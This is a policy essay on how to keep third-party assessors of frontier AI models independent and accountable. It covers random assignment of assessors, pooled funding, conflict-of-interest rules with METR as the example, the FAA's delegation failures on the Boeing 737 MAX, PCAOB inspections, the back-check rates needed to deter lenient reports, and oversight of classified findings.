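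Assigning assessors to developers removes much of the reward for leniency. Suppose one of three assessors misses 60% of serious weaknesses and the other two miss 20% each. If developers always choose the most lenient assessor, 60% of their serious weaknesses will go undetected. Random assignment would reduce the average to 33%, and the lenient assessor would no longer win clients by missing weaknesses. The regulator could then use back-checks to look for that assessor and remove its licence.

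The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, fund them with pooled fees from developers that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which developer. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the plan, argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so Congress should give agencies a useful role overseeing private auditors.

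The plan addresses the main flaw in the FRONTIER Act, which lets developers choose their own verifiers. But a developer that expects a bad result could decline to opt in. Congress could prevent this by accepting only assessments that the clearinghouse assigned. The president could also dismiss the head of a federal clearinghouse and might try to steer a friendly auditor towards a favoured company. Choosing among qualified auditors by public random draw, rather than by an official's judgement, would make that much harder.

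English local government already uses a similar system. Public Sector Audit Appointments, a company set up by the councils' association, appoints auditors and sets fees for councils that opt in, and nearly all do. The system stops these councils from choosing their own auditors, but it has not ensured that there are enough auditors. Auditors finished only about 1% of the 2022–23 audits on time, partly because qualified staff were scarce. An AI clearinghouse could face the same shortage from the start.

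Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund run by an independent nonprofit, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set conditions for assessors, including experience attacking models and good internal security. Companies that helped write those conditions could use them to exclude a critic, so the nonprofit would need to publish its reasons for rejecting any assessor.

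Pooling also doesn't stop the industry as a whole from influencing its assessors. The Tech Trenches blog post *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* cites FINRA, which got $958.8 million of its $1.62 billion operating revenue in 2024 from regulatory fees on its members. The law professor Andrew Tuch read FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found only 18 sanctions against investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or registered offering. This doesn't prove that the funding caused the leniency, but an industry that controls a regulator's budget can limit how much the regulator investigates. A levy with a rate fixed by statute, like the one Mark Thomas proposes on computing providers, would weaken that control.

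For frontier AI, the most promising combination is to fund assessments through a levy fixed by law, choose qualified assessors at random, and assign them for two or three years. Government testers could then repeat part of each assessment. Their budget is open to political pressure, but they would not depend on any developer for work.

### METR and the small pool of experts

Choosing an assessor at random works only if several qualify. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. Many of the remaining specialists have worked for the companies, know people who work there, or take money from the same few donors.

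METR has attracted the most criticism, partly because it has some of the best access. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Critics connect METR to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) notes that METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shared a research centre with some of them.

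Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, alleges that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic organisations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz says his Anthropic shares are entirely in a foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says his organisation did not receive the shares. If a donor's foundation holds a large stake in a developer, an unfavourable assessment of that developer could reduce the money the foundation has to give away. That is a reason to disclose the stake, but not evidence that the donor influenced any assessment.

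METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at the companies are well suited to evaluating their models. A former employee knows how engineers train a model, which records they keep and which explanations don't make sense.

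The critics have different concerns. Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. According to Townhall, David Sacks, the former White House adviser, called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" and suspected an attempt to get rules that would suit the company. Someone who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe may be stricter with developers than most people would be. A shared outlook may have a larger effect on what assessors examine, if they all study catastrophic risks and nobody studies discrimination or fraud.

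By Carpenter and Moss's test, these critics have identified ways METR could be influenced but have not shown a decision that moved away from the public interest. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's February risk report is some evidence against the charge, though it did Anthropic little harm.

Excluding everyone with ties to the companies could make assessments worse. Suppose a team of former company staff finds 90% of serious weaknesses, while a team with no ties finds 50% and reports them all. The connected team would report more weaknesses unless it suppressed over 44% of what it found. This comparison overstates the connected team's value if the team would mainly suppress the findings most expensive for the company, since those matter most to the public. But it shows why a designer should try to limit the effects of ties before banning the people who have them.

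### Recusal, disclosure, cooling-off periods and mixed teams

Recusal means a person with a conflict stays out of a particular assessment. It suits close personal ties and shareholdings, because the person can still assess other companies. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have to step aside, and thinks METR might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under similar rules. With only a few assessors, recusing individuals makes more sense than recusing whole organisations, unless the conflict involves the organisation's leaders or main donors. Bak-Coleman's criticisms suggest that the rules should also cover family members and jobs an assessor expects to take.

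A body can require disclosure without losing staff, but disclosure is weaker than it looks. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. A disclosure is more useful to an official who can remove the assessor than to a reader who can only guess how much to distrust the report. Disclosures should also cover donors' stakes, which Bak-Coleman complains AEF-1 leaves undisclosed.

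A cooling-off period stops someone from moving directly between an assessor and a company. It makes most sense for people leaving an assessor, because hoping for a job at a company can affect how they assess it. American law, for example, stops an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. An AI assessor could ban its staff from joining a company for a year after assessing it, and pay them something in return. A similar wait for people coming from a company would do more harm, since much of what they know could be out of date by the end of it. They could instead start immediately if they sold their shares in the company and did no work on its models.

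Mixed teams do most to counter a shared outlook, which the other rules barely address. A former company engineer could work with a public-health specialist, a security expert from another industry and someone who studies harms to ordinary users. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that even the organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum share board members and advisers, so a team drawn from several of them may be less varied than it seems. The outsiders may also defer to the engineer on technical questions, so they should write down their own conclusions first and be able to attach a dissent to the report.

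### When audits protect large companies

Strict rules about assessors can serve the industry too, as Stigler's theory would predict. The paper Miranda Bogen co-wrote for the Center for Democracy & Technology in September 2026 also warns about capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast. A regulatory moat is a rule that shields large companies from smaller competitors that cannot easily afford to comply. A $1 million annual audit would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue 0.01% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $50 million 2%.

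The FRONTIER Act limits this problem by requiring yearly audits only of developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For them, $1 million is at most about 0.3% of average yearly AI spending. Delay could hurt them more than the cost. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from Amuse on X, a partisan newsletter that supports national AI rules, compares the danger to a city where only three firms can inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. A large developer can keep an assessor on contract all year, while a newer rival might run out of money waiting for one. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would lengthen the wait by disqualifying some assessors.

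Townhall prefers liability, because the cost of lawsuits depends on the harm a product does and not on the company's size. That is fairer to small companies when harms are modest. But a small developer whose model caused $50 billion in damage could not pay for most of it, so the threat of lawsuits would not make it careful enough. A clearinghouse could instead charge developers in proportion to their AI spending and reserve some assessors' time for new entrants. Government testers could take over if no private assessor were free within, say, 60 days.

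## Holding the body to account after delegation

A body that is independent of AI companies may still do its job badly. Its best staff may leave, its tests may go out of date, or its managers may stop looking for problems that would cause them trouble. Someone outside it has to notice these failures and be able to act on them.

### What accountability requires

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a parliamentary committee or a court, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the common use of "accountability" to mean good government in general.

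By this definition, an AI testing institute that publishes its results is transparent but not accountable. It becomes accountable if a committee can summon its director, ask why she did not test a model's ability to design toxins, and act if her answer is poor. The committee doesn't have to impose the penalty itself. Bovens points out that public auditors usually cannot enforce their recommendations, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency. Bad publicity can also count as a consequence.

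In large organisations, it can also be hard to tell who is responsible for a failure, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Suppose a licensed verifier passes a model that terrorists later use. The developer ran some of the tests, a subcontractor tried to break the safeguards, the verifier wrote the report, and a government official approved the method, so each can blame another. A statute can reduce this problem by requiring a named person to sign each decision and state which parts of the work she checked herself.

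### Inspections and complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for legislators to watch an agency. In "police patrols", they regularly examine its work by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With "fire alarms", they give citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge the agency, then wait for complaints. Relying on complaints takes legislators much less time and effort, and it works well when people know they have been harmed, as when a pensioner's payment does not arrive.

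Legislators can inspect an agency's work directly, ask the agency about it, or ask outsiders, but *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) identifies a drawback to each. Direct inspection takes time that delegation was meant to save. The agency may hide what it knows, and outsiders may mislead legislators for their own benefit. If legislators cannot tell whether to reward or punish the agency, they have in effect abdicated, even if they keep the legal power to overrule it. They therefore need to give their informants reasons to tell the truth, such as penalties for lying.

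Most complaints about an AI regulator would come from developers whose models it halts. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) describes the economist Canice Prendergast's finding that an agency's clients complain when it refuses them something but not when it wrongly grants it, much as students rarely protest a mark that is too high. Suppose the regulator wrongly halts three models and wrongly passes three others. Legislators will hear from the developers of the halted models but not from the people endangered by the other three. The legislators may therefore conclude that the regulator is too cautious and press it to be more lenient.

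Rival developers might complain about a lenient decision, but they benefit from a competitor's delay whether or not its model is dangerous. People will eventually stop listening to a campaign group that calls every new model a catastrophe. Cameron and Gordon conclude from a model of elections that accusations by an official's opponents are informative only if voters can verify them with almost no effort. An engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement can seldom offer proof that is so easy to check.

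Rare and secret harms therefore call for regular inspection. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* describes political scientist Elaine Kamarck's proposal for a permanent office in Congress that would collect warnings from all the other oversight bodies each year, in time for the budget. Such an office could notice that an AI regulator had lost its virologists, but it would need people who can test models to find out whether the regulator had missed a dangerous fault in one.

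### How the FAA lost track of the 737 MAX

The FAA had legal powers and a very good safety record when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

For more than 50 years, the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees to check parts of their own companies' designs, because it had limited staff and the employees knew the products. In 2005 it reorganised this system and gave manufacturers more authority. Under the new system, a company such as Boeing managed and paid a unit of its own employees, called authorised representatives, who made certification decisions for the FAA.

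The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing raised the limit from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 on how far the software could move part of the tail, and several FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. Safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. In a simulator, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and he judged the result catastrophic.

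The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) identifies several cases in which authorised representatives did not pass important safety information to the FAA. Some had raised their concerns inside Boeing, but no rule required them to tell the FAA. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.

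That crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. In December FAA analysts estimated that without a repair the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

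Officials could have seen several signs of trouble before the first crash:

- By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, many over its failure to fix known problems. Boeing settled them for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The first payment was about 0.015% of its gross profits from 2010 to 2015.
- In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of authorised representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure".
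- FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including over the MAX's rudder cables.
- The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, and its engineers struggled to combine oversight with certification work.

None of these signs pointed to MCAS, but they were good reasons to examine what Boeing's representatives were approving. A timeline by the Department of Transportation OIG (2020) shows that Boeing, the FAA and the inspector general's own office were all identifying problems with the delegation programme while the FAA was certifying the MAX.

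The House committee blamed "regulatory capture". Its Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The nonpartisan inspector general's office found many of the same weaknesses. The case also fits the definition of drift. Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate but never decided that the agency should stop understanding safety-critical software. The FAA lost that understanding gradually, as aircraft became more complex and company employees did more of the checking.

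The inspector general also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. An overseer who checked only whether officials had completed each step would have approved the 737 MAX too.

### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and those employees can talk to FAA staff directly. Companies face fines for pressuring them or for hiding safety-critical information. The FAA also has to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of certain new designs. The act also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

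These changes have helped less than their sponsors hoped. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, though nobody died. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing, partly because it believed a Boeing employee had pressed an authorised representative to approve an aircraft so that the company could deliver it on time. The representative had judged that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The new rules may have helped the FAA find out, but the pressure had clearly not stopped. Two of the 14 recommendations the inspector general made in 2021 were still open in June 2026. One was to update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft models, the kind of change that had produced MCAS.

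### Warning signs for an AI body

A legislature could track similar signs for an AI regulator, institute or licensed verifier. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, so it should prompt an inspection rather than an automatic penalty.

| Sign | What may have gone wrong | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist posts stay empty for six months | The body relies on developers' staff to explain results | Few candidates exist | Who did the last assessments in that field |
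| No adverse findings | Tests are too easy, or staff fear the reaction | Developers fix faults beforehand | Planted faults and repeat tests |
| Reports arrive late | Managers are negotiating over the wording | New models take longer to test | Dates and changes between drafts |
| Scope narrows | The body has dropped risks it finds hard to test | Another body has taken them over | A list of dropped tests, with reasons |
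| Developers run more of the tests | The body can no longer run them itself | It is avoiding duplication | Whether it can repeat a test without help |
| Managers often overrule staff | Somebody is applying pressure | The staff were wrong | Signed dissents and later results |

Anyone could see within months that the American testing centre had stopped publishing, but an absence of adverse findings takes longer to interpret. If one model in ten deserves an adverse finding, a body that never misses one still has a 12% chance of clearing 20 models in a row, and a 4% chance of clearing 30. At eight reports a year, reaching 30 would take almost four years.

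The body may also learn to avoid the signs without improving its work. If legislators count adverse findings, its staff can add a trivial criticism to every report. Inspectors should therefore read a few of the findings and ask what the developer changed as a result.

### Which mechanisms test the conclusion

A principal can combine several ways of holding a body to account. Some test the body's conclusion, while others test only how the body reached it.

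| Mechanism | Catches | Misses | Main cost | What it constrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Contradictions and ignored evidence | Well-argued mistakes | Staff time, and some risk to secrets | Procedure |
| Reports to the legislature | Delays, dropped work and lost staff | Whatever the body leaves out | Skilled staff to read them | Procedure |
| Court review | Unlawful or unexplained decisions | Badly designed tests | Delay and legal fees | Mostly procedure |
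| Appeals to an expert panel | Errors in a particular decision | Lenient decisions, if only developers can appeal | Scarce experts' time | The conclusion |
| Inspectors general | Pressure, waste and ignored warnings | Technical errors their staff cannot recognise | A separate office | Mostly procedure |
| Whistleblower channels | Suppressed findings and private threats | Problems that staff don't know about | Sorting true reports from false ones | Neither directly, but they can start an inquiry |
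| Back-checks | Measurements that a second team cannot reproduce | Faults that both teams miss | Repeating the work | The conclusion |
| Fixed terms and expiry dates | Long neglect by the principal | Failures between renewals | Uncertainty and lobbying | Whether the official or body keeps its authority |

**Reasons and courts.** Caputo explains that judges can require an agency to give its true reasons and consider all the evidence, even if they cannot tell whether its decision was correct. A court could send back an AI regulator's decision to clear a model if the regulator had ignored a failed test in its own files. But the court would probably not notice if the regulator had used a useless test and described it carefully.

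These requirements can also take a great deal of time and work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of American officials who took three years to change one number in a limit on fine particles in the air, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page explanation. An AI regulator working at that speed would be regulating models that developers had long since replaced. It could instead publish two pages of reasons with an urgent order, then the full record within 30 days. Caputo hopes that AI tools will let courts and legislators query large technical records with little effort. METR's experience with unreliable AI analysts suggests that people would still have to check the answers.

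Appeals are as one-sided as complaints, because developers will challenge halts but not lenient decisions. Many American states address a similar imbalance by paying a public advocate to oppose increases in electricity prices. A public advocate on AI risk could read the unredacted reports and ask an expert panel to reconsider an approval. The panel would have to judge the evidence itself, because reviewing only whether the body had acted reasonably would duplicate the work of a court.

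**Inspectors general and whistleblowers.** The Transportation Department's inspector general reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX's certification only after the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed that review, and that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests while the FAA was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again. The committee began its inquiry in April 2019, weeks after the second crash, because whistleblowers came forward. An earlier report might have saved lives, but employees need a safe place to make one. For employees reporting on an AI body or developers, that place should be an office outside both, with the right to receive confidential documents.

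The president can remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 he dismissed about 17 of them, including the Transportation Department's. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is better protected because it works for Congress. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove that person early. Congress could give the GAO a small team to repeat the regulator's AI assessments and tell legislators when the results were wrong.

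**Expiry dates.** A law that lapses after a few years forces legislators to decide whether a body still deserves its powers. Texas has reviewed its agencies this way since 1977, usually every 12 years, and has abolished dozens of them. But the deadline gives power to anyone who can delay the vote. In 2017 Texas politicians let a bill to extend the state's medical board stall during an unrelated dispute over toilet access, and the governor had to call a special session. An AI developer could benefit greatly from a similar delay. A safer law would require a vote by a fixed date but keep the body's powers in place until legislators vote.

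### The inspectors who check auditors

In the United States, accounting has the longest record of inspecting private assessors. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after auditors were found to have approved fraudulent accounts at Enron and WorldCom. The board is a private nonprofit under the SEC. Each year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years.

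Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the files and question the staff to check whether the auditors had gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. A serious deficiency means they had not, though the audited company's accounts may still have been correct.

| Year of inspection | Audits with a serious deficiency, all inspected firms |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 34% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2023 | 46% |
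| 2024 | 39% |

The four largest American firms did better, at 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. These rates do not apply to all audits, because inspectors deliberately choose many risky ones. A rising rate can also mean that inspectors have become stricter. Still, after two decades of inspections, the biggest firms lacked enough evidence in one out of five inspected audits. AI verifiers have less experience and no settled standards, so a regulator should expect many deficiencies in their early reports and, if it finds none, should first question its inspectors' work.

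Some evidence suggests that inspection makes auditors stricter. Foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States are subject to the board's inspections, but some governments would not let its inspectors in. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors open to inspection were more likely than the others to warn that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment such as the one in Gujarat, because countries that admit inspectors may also differ from the others in other ways.

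Inspections work less well if firms know which files the inspectors will read. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of planned inspections from PCAOB staff, including some who had moved to KPMG, and then re-reviewed the audits on those lists. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI regulator should choose its back-checks at random after the verifier has submitted its report, and tell as few people as possible which ones it chose.

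The board's position has become less secure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and transfer its work to the SEC, but the provision was removed in the Senate. The SEC replaced the board's chair that summer and had filled most of the board with new members by early 2026. A 2010 Supreme Court decision allowed the SEC to dismiss board members at will, and *Trump v. Slaughter* allowed the president to dismiss SEC commissioners. A body that inspects AI verifiers would be equally insecure if it had the same structure.

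### How many reports to check

Suppose a verifier can earn an extra $2 million by writing a lenient report that keeps a client it would otherwise lose. Losing its licence would cost it $40 million in future profits. A back-check exposes a lenient report half the time, and the regulator revokes the licence whenever that happens.

If the regulator checks a share *q* of reports, the verifier's expected loss from one lenient report is *q* × 0.5 × $40 million. This loss equals the verifier's $2 million gain when *q* is 10%, so the regulator has to check at least 10% of reports. In general, the minimum share is *G*/(*d* × *r* × *L*), where *G* is the gain from leniency, *d* is the chance that a check exposes a bad report, *r* is the chance that the regulator then revokes the licence, and *L* is the cost of losing it.

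To deter a verifier that cares only about money, the regulator has to check 40% of reports if it revokes the licence only one time in four. If it revokes the licence less than one time in ten, even checking every report would not be enough.

The minimum checking rate is a little higher, because a verifier can lose its licence only once. If it writes four lenient reports before the regulator checks any of them, it gains $8 million. At a checking rate of 10%, its chance of being caught at least once is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, so its expected loss is $7.4 million. The regulator would have to check about 11% of reports to remove the profit.

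The threat of revoking a verifier's licence is much weaker in a market with only three verifiers, because the regulator may not dare to carry it out. If each verifier served two of the six largest developers, losing one would leave the others with 50% more work each. The verifiers can predict the regulator's reluctance. After one revocation, the two that remain are even harder to replace, so the threat to them is weaker still.

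A smaller penalty that the regulator always uses may therefore deter better than a larger one it usually avoids. If every exposed bad report cost the verifier $20 million, the regulator would need to check only 20% of reports, half as many as when it revokes one licence in four. A small firm might not have $20 million, so the regulator could hold back part of the firm's fees until the period for back-checks ended. The legislature could also fund a public team that could take over a verifier's clients for a few months, which would make the threat of revocation more credible.

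In the United States, fines may take a long time to impose. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose fines for fraud in its own hearings and had to seek them before a jury. Courts have not decided how far that ruling would apply to a licensing system for AI verifiers.

Honest verifiers can also lose their licences because of mistaken back-checks. Suppose 10% of reports are checked, and the checks wrongly condemn 5% of the sound ones they cover. A careful verifier that writes four reports a year would then have an 18% chance of losing its licence by mistake within ten years. A third team should therefore repeat the work before the regulator revokes a licence.

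### Accountability without political control

A body that has to answer to politicians is open to pressure from them. Bovens distinguishes control, which includes giving orders beforehand, from accountability, which means explaining a decision afterwards. A statute could bar ministers and legislators from telling an institute what to conclude about a model it is assessing, but let them question its director as closely as they like once it has reported.

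This rule does not remove the conflict. Bovens notes that people often change what they do because they expect a forum to judge it badly, so a director who faces an angry hearing after every halt may stop ordering halts even if no one tells her to. This is partly how accountability is meant to work, since she should also hesitate to order a halt on poor evidence. The difficulty is making her worry more about whether her decisions are right than about whether they are popular.

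A legislature could tie the consequences for the institute's head to the quality of her work over several years. It might open an inquiry into her leadership if back-checks contradicted more than a set share of the institute's findings, but not because it disliked a particular finding. It could also have outside scientists judge the institute's methods and courts judge whether it obeyed the law, while legislators decided its goals and budget. In the United States, these rules would not stop the president from dismissing her, but they would make a dismissal harder to explain.

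Adding more forums does not always help. Politicians, courts, auditors, fellow professionals and the public apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Answering to them also takes time. If five forums each require ten days of staff work a month, an institute with ten scientists spends about a quarter of its working time on them. A single annual inspection whose results every forum can use would leave more time for testing models.

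### Overseeing classified findings

An AI body will have to keep some findings secret, such as exactly how testers obtained a weapons protocol. Secrecy prevents complaints and outside criticism, and officials can also use it to hide an embarrassing result.

When a body's work is secret, the usual remedy is oversight by a small group whose members may see the secrets, such as the intelligence committees in Congress. These members depend heavily on what the agencies choose to tell them, and they can't ask an outside expert whether what they hear makes sense.

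American surveillance law shows why such a forum should have somebody examine the original evidence. A secret court approves government applications to monitor suspected foreign agents, usually after hearing only the government's side. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general examined a sample of 29 applications by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The FBI could not find the supporting files for four of them, and the inspector general found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in the other 25. The department later said that very few of the errors were important enough to affect a case. Still, judges had approved the applications without seeing the problems because they relied on the government's summaries.

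For classified AI assessments, a legislature could give a team outside the body security clearances and let it choose reports at random to check. The team would need the model and the test records as well as the report. It could then publish, without describing any weapon, how many assessments it had repeated, how many results it could not reproduce and how often officials had rejected its advice. When a developer challenges a secret finding in court, a lawyer with clearance could examine the evidence and argue against the government. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to appoint such lawyers since 2015.

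The statute should also set a time limit on secrecy. A finding could become public after a year unless an official gave the outside team a written reason to keep it secret. Some findings would stay secret for much longer, but officials could not withhold a finding just because it would embarrass a developer.
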